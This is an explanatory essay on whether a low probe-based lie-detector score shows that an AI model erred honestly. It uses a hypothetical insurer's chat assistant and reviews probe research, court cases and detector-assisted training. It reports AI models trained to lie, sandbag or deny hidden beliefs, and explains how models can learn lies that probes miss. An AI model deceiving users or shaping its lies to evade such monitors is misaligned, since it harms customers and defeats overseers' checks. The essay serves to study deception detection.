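# How much a clean lie-detector reading counts in defence of an AI system accused of deception

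## What a clean reading is and what it is offered to prove

Lie detectors for language models, the kind of program behind chat assistants, estimate whether a model believes something it has just written is false. Many ignore the wording and analyse the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads and writes text. A small classifier called a probe turns those numbers into a score, and a score above a set threshold counts as a sign of lying.

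Researchers build lie detectors for AI systems mostly to catch deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) names auditing, monitoring and after-the-fact investigation as possible uses. But when a model has said something false and is accused of lying, the company behind it can also cite a clean reading, meaning a score below the detector's threshold, as evidence that the model made an honest mistake. How far anyone should accept that argument depends on what the detector can pick up, how the company trained the model, and who ran the test and chose what to report.

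Suppose a man with a heart condition is buying travel insurance through an insurer's chat assistant. He asks whether the policy will pay out if his heart forces him to cancel, and the assistant says it will. But the policy wording, which the insurer had included in the assistant's instructions, excludes any condition diagnosed in the past two years, and he was diagnosed fourteen months ago. He buys the policy, falls ill, cancels a £3,000 trip and gets nothing back. He complains that the assistant had been given the exclusion and lied to make the sale. The insurer replies with a one-page technical report. Its engineers ran a probe on the assistant's activations for that reply, and the score was 0.18, below the 0.50 threshold for a lie. The insurer concludes that the assistant got it wrong in good faith.

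### From activations to a score

A lie and a mistake can use the same words, so rereading the reply will not settle whether the system lied. This is why there is interest in examining the model's internal activations. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer dangerous requests with convincing but deliberately useless instructions. Every monitor in that study that judged only the text mistook these answers for genuine ones, while probes on the activations could tell them apart.

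Researchers build a probe from paired examples of the model being honest and being dishonest, with each pair differing as little as possible in anything else. Cooney and colleagues describe the method behind a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 and that several later teams adopted. The model receives an instruction either to be honest or to deceive, followed by a simple factual statement with its last five words cut off. Only the instruction varies, so the classifier learns whatever difference the instruction makes inside the model. The set of examples can be small, and the study of fake instructions used 306 pairs.

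A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. The next decision in building a probe is which layers to read, and most probes read only one. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probe accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing, in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and fell slightly towards the end. Readings from a probe at a badly chosen layer, including clean ones, therefore mean very little.

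The classifier itself is simple. Write h for the list of activations at one token. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that push the probe's output towards 1 for dishonest examples and towards 0 for honest ones. This method is called logistic regression. The probe relies on one weighted sum of the activations, which picks out a single direction in activation space. Boxo and colleagues found that deception could be detected along many such directions, from about 20 in one small model to nearly 100 in two larger ones, so a given probe may pick up only one of them.

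The probe scores each token in a reply and averages the scores. Suppose the assistant's reply was 200 tokens long, with 20 in the false sentence and most of the others in harmless text about baggage and dental emergencies. If every token in the false sentence scored 0.90 and every other token scored 0.10, the average would be 0.18, the figure in the insurer's report. The report would show the same figure if every token in the reply had scored 0.18.

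The designer also has to pick the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set theirs at the level that 1% of replies to ordinary requests would exceed, using a public dataset called Alpaca. If ordinary replies are honest, this choice sets how often the probe wrongly flags them as lies, but the designer doesn't directly choose the share of lies it catches.

In another design, Cooney and colleagues ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activations at the point where it answers yes or no. The insurer's page would need to give the design, layer, averaging method and threshold its engineers used before anyone else could even repeat the measurement.

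### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the insurer's probe has had a trial on 200 replies whose status nobody disputes. The figures are invented.

| | Flagged as a lie | Clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 60 | 40 |
| 100 honest replies | 1 | 99 |

The hit rate is the share of lies that the probe flags, here 60%, and the miss rate is the other 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest statements that it flags, here 1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest statements not flagged, (0.60 + 0.99) / 2, or about 0.80, where chance is 0.5. It gives the two groups equal weight, so having far more honest statements than lies in a test set does not by itself raise it.

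All of these figures depend on the threshold. If the engineers lowered it from 0.50 to 0.35, the probe might flag 85 of the lies and 10 of the honest replies. Balanced accuracy would rise to about 0.88 and the miss rate would fall to 15%, but there would be ten times as many false alarms.

Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. Pairing every lie with every honest reply gives 10,000 pairs, and AUROC is the share of them in which the lie has the higher score. If the lie scores higher in 9,000 pairs, the AUROC is 0.9. Chance would again give 0.5. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks replies, but a probe can rank them well and still miss most lies because its threshold is too high. The insurer's customer needs to know the miss rate at the threshold the insurer used, which was 0.50.

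### Lies, mistakes and reflexes

Cooney and colleagues use a definition common in this research, on which a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes, in that context, to be false. They acknowledge that everyday usage generally adds an intention to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) concentrates on this narrower kind of case, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. The man with the heart condition is alleging the same, since he thinks the assistant lied in order to sell. A probe for lies tests at most whether the assistant knew its statement was false.

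An honest error is a false statement made without believing the contrary. The obvious example is a slip, such as the assistant misreading the two-year clause. Smith and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which a model has been trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. They think the model is probably carrying out a learned response, without trying to make Alice believe anything. The insurer's assistant could have learned a similar response from old sales chats in which the answer to "am I covered?" was nearly always yes. Such an error is honest only in a loose sense, but the assistant need not have believed the contrary.

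Instructions can also change a model's beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to talk it out of the claim, and they judged that the instruction had changed what the model believed about itself. When the prompts looked more like fiction, asking Gemini to stop role-playing almost always brought it back to its real identity. If the insurer's instructions had stated that the policy covers all heart conditions, the assistant would have repeated this sincerely, and the clean reading would be correct even though whoever wrote the instructions had lied.

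Evidence that the assistant held the contrary belief could come from how it behaves in other contexts. In their tests with trivia questions, Cooney and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and treat that as evidence that it knows the answer. They also check whether a model uses information it denies having. One model that they trained to conceal its view of the user's sex denied having any such information when asked, yet used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French. The insurer could similarly put the customer's question to the assistant many times with no sale in prospect. If the assistant cited the exclusion every time, that would strengthen the suspicion that it lied, but would not prove it, because, as Smith and colleagues warn, a belief that a model shows in one context may be absent in another that looks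 much the same.

Some philosophers object to saying that a language model has beliefs, because they think it has no mind. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines belief in a weaker sense that doesn't require a mind, and this sense is enough for the dispute. The objection wouldn't help the insurer anyway, because an assistant without beliefs could not have lied or believed what it said.

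The probe can't detect two other faults. One is carelessness, since an assistant can answer sincerely without making enough effort to get the answer right. The other is misleading someone with a true statement. If the assistant had replied that plenty of customers with heart conditions choose this policy, the man might have bought it on the same false assumption, and a lie detector would have had no false statement to find.

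### Which accusations honest error would answer

The defence meets one accusation squarely, that of knowing falsehood. Many real complaints do not depend on it.

A Canadian case was similar to the insurer's. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy page ruled out applications after travel. The claim before the Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and resulting loss. The tribunal called the airline's suggestion that it could not be liable for what the chatbot said "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable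 care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. A clean reading would not have changed the result, because the claim did not depend on what the chatbot believed.

State of mind mattered in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, but it was the company's, so OpenAI won without anyone having to examine ChatGPT's beliefs. ChatGPT had wrongly told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the Georgia court's order in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). On negligence, the court found that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. On "actual malice", which in American law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding the risk, it relied on an expert's unrebutted account of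 OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, also describes its argument as being about what the company knew and how hard it had tried.

A court probably would not treat a model's belief as its owner's. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) calls it unclear whether courts would ever attribute intent to an AI system, and expects them to consider what the people who built it indirectly intended or could reasonably have foreseen. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes inferring the developer's or deployer's intent from the goals they built into the system, by analogy with rules that pool the knowledge of a company's employees even when no individual employee is at fault. On that approach, if an insurer's system was rewarded for every policy sold, that would count against the insurer, and a low lie-detector score on one reply would do little to rebut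 it.

*Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021) proposes dropping the question of belief for most purposes. It distinguishes honesty, saying what one believes, from truthfulness, saying what is true, and proposes that AI systems be required to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Applying this standard doesn't require finding out why the system made the statement. The paper mentions company spokespeople who sincerely believe a falsehood, and notes that a system rewarded for certain falsehoods might come to believe them. If the rules forbade only lying, a company selling insurance would therefore do best with an assistant that sincerely believed whatever helped sales.

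Pleading honest error may even hurt the insurer. It would have to concede that the answer was false, and it could be asked why it gave customers an assistant that could misread the company's policy. Running a lie detector also doesn't show much care of the relevant kind, since such a detector should not flag a sincere mistake.

Whether an AI system lied or made a mistake probably matters more in a safety investigation than in a consumer claim. Cooney and colleagues note that a single harmful action is hard to tell from a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas evidence that the model also held a harmful goal gives more reason to expect further attempts. A regulator deciding whether to let the insurer's assistant keep running would want to know whether it had lied or made a mistake. A brief search found no court case or regulatory proceeding in which someone had offered a probe reading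 to settle such a question, though it did not cover the rulings of 2026.

### The argument and its premises

Set out in full, the insurer's defence needs three premises, which may be called detection, training and reporting.

1. Detection: the probe detects lies of this kind in this model.
2. Training: nothing in the model's training shaped it to read as honest.
3. Reporting: the reading offered is representative and complete.

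Therefore the model probably believed what it said.

The detection premise depends on how closely the test matches the case. The recipe above trains a probe on a model that is obeying an instruction to deceive about simple facts. The man with the heart condition alleges that an assistant lied to close a sale, though nobody had told it to lie. Whether a probe that is accurate in the first situation is also accurate in the second is an empirical question, and Cooney and colleagues conclude from their own tests that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

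The training premise is about what a low score means in this particular assistant. If its makers had rewarded it for replies that the probe passed, it might have learned either to be honest or to lie in ways that score low. We would expect a score like the insurer's 0.18 in either case. Many companies build their assistants on somebody else's model, and the insurer may not know how its supplier trained the one it bought.

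Reporting covers everything between the measurement and the page the customer reads. The engineers may have tried one probe or a dozen, at one layer or at forty. They may have scored the whole reply because the false sentence alone scored 0.90. None of this requires a false statement in the report, and the customer cannot see it.

If any of the three premises fails, the reading loses most or all of its weight, though it does not become evidence of a lie. Even if all three hold, the conclusion as worded is slightly too strong. A clean reading is evidence only that the assistant did not believe its statement was false, and an assistant that answered by reflex may have had no belief either way. The weaker conclusion is enough for the insurer, because a false statement made without a contrary belief is already an honest error. The "probably" also depends on how likely a lie was before anyone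 ran the probe, and a lie was more likely from an assistant trained on sales figures than from one with nothing to gain.

A clean reading from the insurer's probe is much weaker evidence of honesty than a flag would have been of lying. The trial ran the probe at a single threshold on equal numbers of lies and honest replies. Only 1 of the 61 flagged replies was a false alarm, but 40 of the 139 clean replies were lies the probe had missed. A flag was therefore 60 times as common among the lies as among the honest replies, while a clean reading was only about two and a half times as common among the honest replies as among the lies. This second figure is the likelihood ratio of a clean reading.

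A strict threshold makes a clean reading weaker evidence of honesty. Limiting false alarms to 1% protects honest models from wrongful accusation, which is sensible in an alarm, but every lie that scores below the higher threshold produces a clean reading. At the extreme, a probe that never flagged anything would have no false alarms and would clear every liar.

Lies unlike those in the probe's training examples also affect the two kinds of reading differently. If the probe's hit rate on such lies drops from 60% to 5% while its false-alarm rate stays at 1%, an alarm is still five times as common among lies as among honest replies, so it remains worth investigating. But a clean reading now appears for 99% of honest replies and 95% of lies, so the insurer's 0.18 has almost no value as evidence, even though the probe is working as its makers calibrated it.

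## Whether a probe's tested accuracy carries over to the model in dispute

Early research was encouraging for anyone in the insurer's position. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their 2025 probe flagged at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They had trained it on simple factual statements, yet it also worked in more elaborate settings. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included deliberate underperformance in safety evaluations and an insider-trading scenario. In the insider-trading scenario, a model plays a trading bot that receives a tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The model can lie but isn't told to, which is fairly close to what the man with the heart condition alleges.

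A probe that good would give clean readings to 99% of honest statements but only 4% of lies. Its likelihood ratio would be about 25, ten times the figure in the insurer's imaginary trial, so a clean reading from it would be strong evidence that a statement was honest.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* provides more support through its work on fake dangerous instructions. Few people can tell whether a chemical recipe is deliberately useless, so the researchers also told models to answer maths problems deceptively, since anyone can check those answers. One model, QwQ-32B, sometimes gave a wrong answer as instructed and sometimes ignored the instruction and answered correctly. The probe reliably separated the two groups. Since both had received the same instruction, the probe must have been detecting more than the instruction. The fake recipes scored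 like the deliberately wrong maths answers, and separation was more reliable in larger models. The researchers could also steer a model away from deception by altering its activations along the direction the probe reads, which suggests that this direction plays some part in producing the lie.

### The correction to the 96% figure

Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 probe and could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The published method sets the threshold using the average score of each whole reply. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded, which gives long replies more influence than short ones. With the threshold set as the method describes, the probe flagged 73.2% of the lies in the same role-playing test. The corrected threshold must have been higher, since fewer lies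 reached it.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the correction weakens an alarm only slightly, from 96 times as common among lies as among honest statements to 73 times. It weakens a clean reading much more, because the share of lies that pass rises from 4% to nearly 27%. A clean reading goes from about 25 times as common among honest statements as among lies to less than 4 times, so most of the probe's apparent power to clear a model came from one calibration error.

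Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable, and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could shift the hit rate a great deal. The insurer therefore can't rely on a published miss rate, even if its engineers followed a published method. The engineers would have to measure the miss rate on their own assistant at their threshold of 0.50.

### Lies told on instruction

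Most of the early evidence came from a handful of mid-sized models. Cooney and colleagues extended it to 31 open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download), ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Their test has about 5,000 replies to trivia questions. Each question appears twice, once with one of 64 instructions that encourage honesty and once with one of 64 that lead the model to lie by pressuring it, giving it a role to play or simply ordering it to. Half of the instructions that lead the model to lie also tell it to stick to its story if challenged.

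They compared four detectors. Two were probes, the one from 2025 and their own follow-up probe, which involves asking the model whether it lied. The third asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its reply and looked for a pattern in the probability the model assigned to each answer. The fourth was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the reasoning the tested model had written before answering.

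All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging, because cleverer models might have hidden their lies better. The older probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84. If its false-alarm rate on honest answers was the intended 1%, it caught about 69% of lies, and a clean reading had a likelihood ratio of a little over 3, much like the corrected figure above.

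The general trend is a weak guide to a probe's accuracy on any one model, though. The older probe scored 0.64 on one small Qwen model and 0.95 on several others, but on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the test, it scored only 0.84, the median. Two reasonable probes can also score very differently on the same model. On Gemma 4 31B, the older probe scored 0.95 and the follow-up probe 0.68. An accuracy figure describes one probe on one model, so the customer would need the figure for the insurer's own probe and model.

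Another problem is that the test contains hardly any honest errors, which are what the insurer claims its assistant made. The test uses only questions that the model can answer correctly, so almost all of its honest replies must be correct. We therefore can't tell from the test how often a probe flags an honest error. A probe that responds partly to a statement being false, or to the model being unsure of it, would flag some honest errors too. Clean readings would then be less common among honest errors than the 99% assumed in these calculations.

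### Lies that come from training

If the insurer's assistant lied without being told to, the habit probably came from its training. Researchers study this situation with model organisms, which are models they train to show a known bad behaviour so that they can test detection methods on them.

Cooney and colleagues made 13 of these from two closely related Qwen models. They wrote an instruction describing a secret behaviour, collected the base model's replies under that instruction, had another model lightly edit them, and then trained the base model on the edited replies with the instruction removed. One of the resulting models invents academic citations when the subject is AI safety. Another deliberately underperforms in maths, but only when the question is in English. A third kind conceals what it believes the user's sex to be. All of them deny the behaviour when asked about it directly.

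The researchers then asked direct questions about the secret, mixed with similar questions on which the model had nothing to hide. Models with a secret about the user's sex got 78 questions on that subject and 80 on matters such as age or hair colour. The medians were as follows.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, lies on instruction | AUROC, trained lies |
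|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If false alarms stayed near 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the older probe detected about 5% of lies and gave the other 95% a clean reading. The likelihood ratio for a clean reading would be barely above 1 for the older probe and about 1.4 for the follow-up probe. These are rough conversions from medians, but a clean reading from either probe counts for very little on lies like these.

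The AUROC figures are not as bad. With both probes, a lie still scored higher than an honest answer in three out of four pairings, so the scores still carried some information about lying. The probes failed mainly because most of the lies no longer reached the threshold. If the assistant's lies rarely reach 0.50, the insurer gives the customer almost no evidence of honesty by showing that 0.18 is below that threshold. It would be more useful to compare 0.18 with the assistant's scores when it answers similar questions honestly. If those scores are usually about 0.05, then 0.18 begins to look suspicious.

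To test whether training caused the probes' poorer results, Cooney and colleagues gave one of the untrained base models the instruction about the user's sex and let it lie on that basis. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its poorer result on the trained versions points to the training. The older probe was at chance even on the base model, so it could not detect this kind of lie with or without the training. Cooney and colleagues ran this control for only one of the three families of model organisms, so the cause of the decline in the others is less certain.

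Cooney and colleagues retrained each detector for every model organism, and performance still fell. The same could happen to the insurer's probe, even if its engineers fitted it to the finished assistant and not to an earlier version.

Only GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the written reasoning, still scored well on the trained lies, at 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies where the model's reasoning gave clear signs of the hidden belief, so the evidence this judge needed was always there. They also hadn't asked the models to keep their reasoning innocent-looking. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers, the same judge scored 0.53 even on lies told on instruction. If the insurer's assistant does write out its reasoning, the customer should ask for it. A line such as "the exclusion applies, but mentioning it will lose the sale" would be much stronger evidence than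 a probe score. An innocent-looking line would be weaker evidence, for the same reason that a clean probe reading is.

These model organisms learned by imitating replies that the base model gave under instruction, so their lies probably still resemble instructed ones. Lying that arose from sales targets might look different inside the model, and Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer to this kind of lying.

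### Kinds of lie that probes miss

A probe's accuracy can drop when the disputed lie differs from its training examples, even if nobody has trained the model to deceive. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes for four open-weight models on a single kind of lie, in which a model is told to deceive and misjudges a true-or-false statement that it can normally get right. With 3,000 examples and access to the models' internal layers, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on new lies of the same kind, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

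The probes' performance on unfamiliar lies held steady up to about 560 training examples, then declined slightly, even as their performance on familiar lies kept improving. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were partly learning traces of the instruction to deceive, which are absent when a model lies without being told to. An engineer who adds examples to push in-house accuracy towards 0.99 could therefore be making the probe worse at detecting the kind of lie that a customer later complains about.

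Some of the accuracy on familiar lies came from the text rather than the activations. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.78 on one model and 0.91 on another using only the text. That part of the accuracy doesn't help in a case where a lie and a mistake would have used the same words.

The lies in this study came from *Liars' Bench*, a collection that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025 and that covers several reasons for lying and several things to lie about. They found that existing detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings, especially where the conversation alone does not reveal the lie. In the insurance dispute, too, the conversation alone does not show whether the system lied.

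Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) show in *Beyond Liars' Bench* how uneven the failures are. They trained probes on direct fabrications and tested them on four kinds of lie from the collection, using a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs for a standard probe at two depths. The last column shows roughly the best result one could hope for, from a probe fitted to half of the same test set and tested on the other half, with the activations taken after a follow-up question.

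| Kind of lie | Early layer | Deeper layer | Probe fitted to this kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the user of a falsehood about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying a secret belief about the user's sex | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picking a wrong answer when the right one could do harm | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying that it knows something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

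In the bottom row, the probe did worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.13 means that the lie had the lower score in 87 pairings out of 100, so a low score pointed towards lying. Moustafa and colleagues note that the original benchmark found a similar AUROC, 0.12, on a different model. Yet a probe fitted to this kind of lie could detect it almost perfectly, so the model's activations did contain the information, and the standard probe measured the wrong pattern.

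Selling insurance is very different from denying hazardous knowledge, but a sales assistant could easily tell a similar lie by saying it has no information about a policy's exclusions. These studies don't test whether scores would also be reversed for that lie.

The examples a probe learns from largely determine which lies it finds. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the layer, the factual statements, the choice of tokens and the pair of instructions telling the model to be honest or dishonest. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the differences in performance, and no other choice accounted for more than 3%. Across ten tests on one Gemma model, a probe built with the standard instructions had AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984, with an average of 0.689. The best all-round replacement for those instructions raised the average only to 0.721.

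The standard probe's AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than chance, came from a test in which models misstate facts they know because they are under pressure to do so. This is close to what the man with the heart condition alleges. The best probe on this test had an AUROC of 0.697 and was trained using an instruction to give the more favourable or convenient answer, even if it was inaccurate.

Picking the best probe for each test after seeing the results brought the average to 0.797. An investigator can't choose a probe that way, but does know from the accusation what kind of lie to look for. The insurer's engineers could have built a probe for convenient falsehoods told to customers, though it might not have worked. When Natarajan and colleagues matched probes in advance to 16 kinds of deception, the matched probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the top three probes for that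 kind of deception in only eight.

Natarajan and colleagues describe a model playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation. It gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX, and the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may score a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If they are right, a sales assistant that lied to make a sale might get a low deception score because its role seemed to require the lie. This hypothesis is drawn from individual replies, but it would be easy to test the insurer's probe for the effect.

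### Whether the test lies were lies

Every error rate so far depends on the replies labelled as lies being lies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers often can't know whether they were. A false answer that looks like a lie may be a reflex, as in the Alice example, or a sincere answer from a model whose instructions changed its beliefs. The model may also be playing a role.

Acting is a particular problem because many tests rely on invented scenarios. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, which the benchmark counts as dishonest, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as a character in a story would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to have written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety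 researcher. They also question whether the model is just acting in the insider-trading scenario, which gives it an elaborate persona as a trading bot called Alpha. Some of the most favourable evidence for probes therefore comes from cases where the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

An early version of one *Liars' Bench* test had a different flaw. The prompt told the model that a correct answer would help the user make a weapon, and asked it to reply with only a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying to refuse while keeping to the one-letter format, because a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to say so. They acknowledge that it may instead have meant to deceive the user and failed to hide it.

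Cooney and colleagues found a simpler fault when they used a language model to check the labels in a version of that test. The model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the replies marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. They are unsure how much this affects results. It may partly explain why even a probe fitted to this kind of lie scored no higher than about 0.8 in the table above.

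Wrong labels can make a probe look worse or better than it is. In the insurer's imaginary trial, the probe missed 40 of the 100 replies labelled as lies. Suppose that in 25 of those 40 the model no longer held the contrary belief. Those 25 were not lies, so the probe missed only 15 of 75 real lies. The miss rate falls to 20%, and the likelihood ratio of a clean reading doubles to about 5. But the wrong labels could just as well be among the 60 replies the probe flagged. If 30 of those were only play-acting, the probe missed 40 of 70 real lies. The miss rate is then 57% and the likelihood ratio about 1.7.

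The insurer might say that the poor results on trained liars are no evidence against its probe, because those models may have come to believe what they said or learned to give false answers by reflex. This is a fair point about older model organisms. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of them and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The makers of one set wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning underperforming on purpose.

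The objection is weaker against the 13 models that Cooney and colleagues trained themselves, because the team checked for the hidden belief in two ways. They read the models' written reasoning, and they set tasks where the belief would matter but wasn't mentioned. Models with a secret belief about the user's sex acted on it in 60% of such tasks in one version and 78% in the other, compared with 49% for a similar model from *Liars' Bench*. On 94% of disguised maths questions, the maths underperformers reasoned about underperforming. A model can hold a firm belief without using it every time, so these results are fairly good. The most likely explanation for the probes' poor scores is that they missed real lies.

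Some doubt remains because the training examples included written reasoning, and the models may have learned to recite the belief as well as the denial. Smith and colleagues also point out that using reasoning as the test of a lie leaves out lies that a model tells without spelling them out, so a detector that detects only spelled-out lies could get a perfect score.

Other ways of establishing what a model believes also have gaps. Researchers can train a model on documents that assert some fact, but the model doesn't always come to believe it, especially if the fact is implausible. They can look for the belief in the model's activations, though Cooney and colleagues think it is hard to get reliable evidence that way. Or they can put the information in the model's instructions and assume the model believes it, which usually seems reasonable when the information is plausible. This last assumption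 helps the customer, since the insurer had given the assistant the policy wording and an exclusion for recent diagnoses is plausible, but the assistant could still have misread the wording.

Every method of testing a probe is also somewhat circular, because showing that a model is lying requires a researcher to first detect its real belief, which is already a kind of lie detection. Tests therefore include only lies that someone could detect in at least one setting, so published miss rates may be too low for models that hide their lies most thoroughly.

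Smith and colleagues leave open whether a probe trained on simple lies would work on serious ones. They argue that nobody can yet check, because researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. The insurer's argument depends on a low miss rate, and doubtful labels make that rate harder to establish.

### Using a detector without settling what the model believed

Lie detectors may still be worth having. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope and a strong hope for them. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one of several tools in an audit, even if it detects only general misbehaviour that tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that it could support confident claims about belief, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

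Suppose a regulator had 50,000 of the assistant's conversations and time to read 500. Reading the 500 with the highest probe scores would be sensible even if the probe's AUROC were 0.75. If half of those were harmless, the regulator would have wasted some time, but it could check the rest against the policy wording without deciding what the assistant had believed. It also wouldn't need to treat the 49,500 unread conversations as honest.

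The insurer's defence depends on the strong hope, since it uses one low score to establish what the assistant believed about one sentence. Starting from even odds, 95% confidence requires a likelihood ratio of 19. The original 96% hit rate would have been enough, but the corrected rate is far too low, and the results on trained lies are worse still. Cooney and colleagues found that even after extensive tuning, the best probe of the usual single-layer type reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on one of the strongest models they tested, using lies the model was instructed to tell. They conclude that the strong hope is well beyond current methods, while the weak one remains plausible. None of their models had been trained with rewards that depended on a lie detector's verdicts, and they name training against detectors as an important next test.

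## What training with a lie detector does to later readings

Companies can use a lie detector while training a model, as well as after it has gone wrong. In detector-assisted training, the detector's results affect which outputs are rewarded, and the model learns to produce more outputs like those. This is meant to stop the model from lying, but the model might instead learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* and found that either can happen, depending on how the training is set up.

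### An alarm for the people who grade replies

Developers usually finish a chat model by asking people to choose between pairs of replies and training the model to give the kind they prefer. People who can't check a reply may prefer a false one that sounds better, and proper checking is expensive. Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, says it could cost thousands of dollars to check the record of one AI coding session closely enough to find any deception. Developers could use a lie detector to decide which replies are worth paying to check.

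Cundy and Gleave had language models write 65,000 short conversations for their experiment. In each one, an assistant has a list of facts in its instructions, and a user asks about one or more of them. Each conversation has two prepared replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant admits the incident in the truthful reply and denies it in the deceptive one. The insurer's assistant was in a similar position, because its instructions included the exclusion when the customer asked about his heart.

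They built a probe from 5% of the conversations and let it decide who would judge the pairs used for training. If the probe flagged the deceptive reply, the pair went to a careful labeller who could recognise deception and strongly preferred the truth. If it didn't, the pair went to a cheap labeller who preferred the deceptive reply. No real people took part. A formula stood in for both labellers, with a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie:

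chance of preferring the truth = e^(reward for truth) / (e^(reward for truth) + e^(reward for lie))

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie 12%. The paper gives about 5% for detected lies, but the formula yields 12%, which matches *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a plain-language summary from FAR.AI, where Cundy and Gleave work.

Cundy stresses that the probe never contributed directly to the reward and influenced the model only through these preferences. A company could therefore say truthfully that it had never rewarded its assistant for a low probe score, even though a probe's alarms had shaped the preferences it was trained on. The insurer's customer would need to ask whether any detector's verdict had affected, even indirectly, which replies earned a reward.

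### Why undetected lies pay best

Suppose the probe catches a share t of lies. A model that lies without regard to the probe earns −1 for each lie caught and 2 for each lie missed, so on average a lie earns

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth always earns 1. Lying earns the same on average when the probe's hit rate, t, is one third, so at any higher hit rate this model would do better to be honest. At 80%, its lies would earn −0.4 on average.

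But a model that tells only the kinds of lie the probe misses, instead of lying at random, earns 2 every time, however few kinds there are. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their method leaves this incentive in place. Honesty therefore earns the most only if the model does not find the detector's gaps during training.

Developers still have a good reason to try the method. Suppose they have 120,000 replies, a tenth of them lies, and an easily built probe that catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the truthful replies. Cundy and Gleave calculate that building the probe and following up its alarms would take 18,000 careful checks. If the developers spread that many checks at random, a lie would receive an average reward of about 1.5, more than a truthful reply would. If they used the probe to direct the checks, the average reward for a lie would be −0.4. A company that used a detector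 this way may have been sincerely trying to produce an honest assistant.

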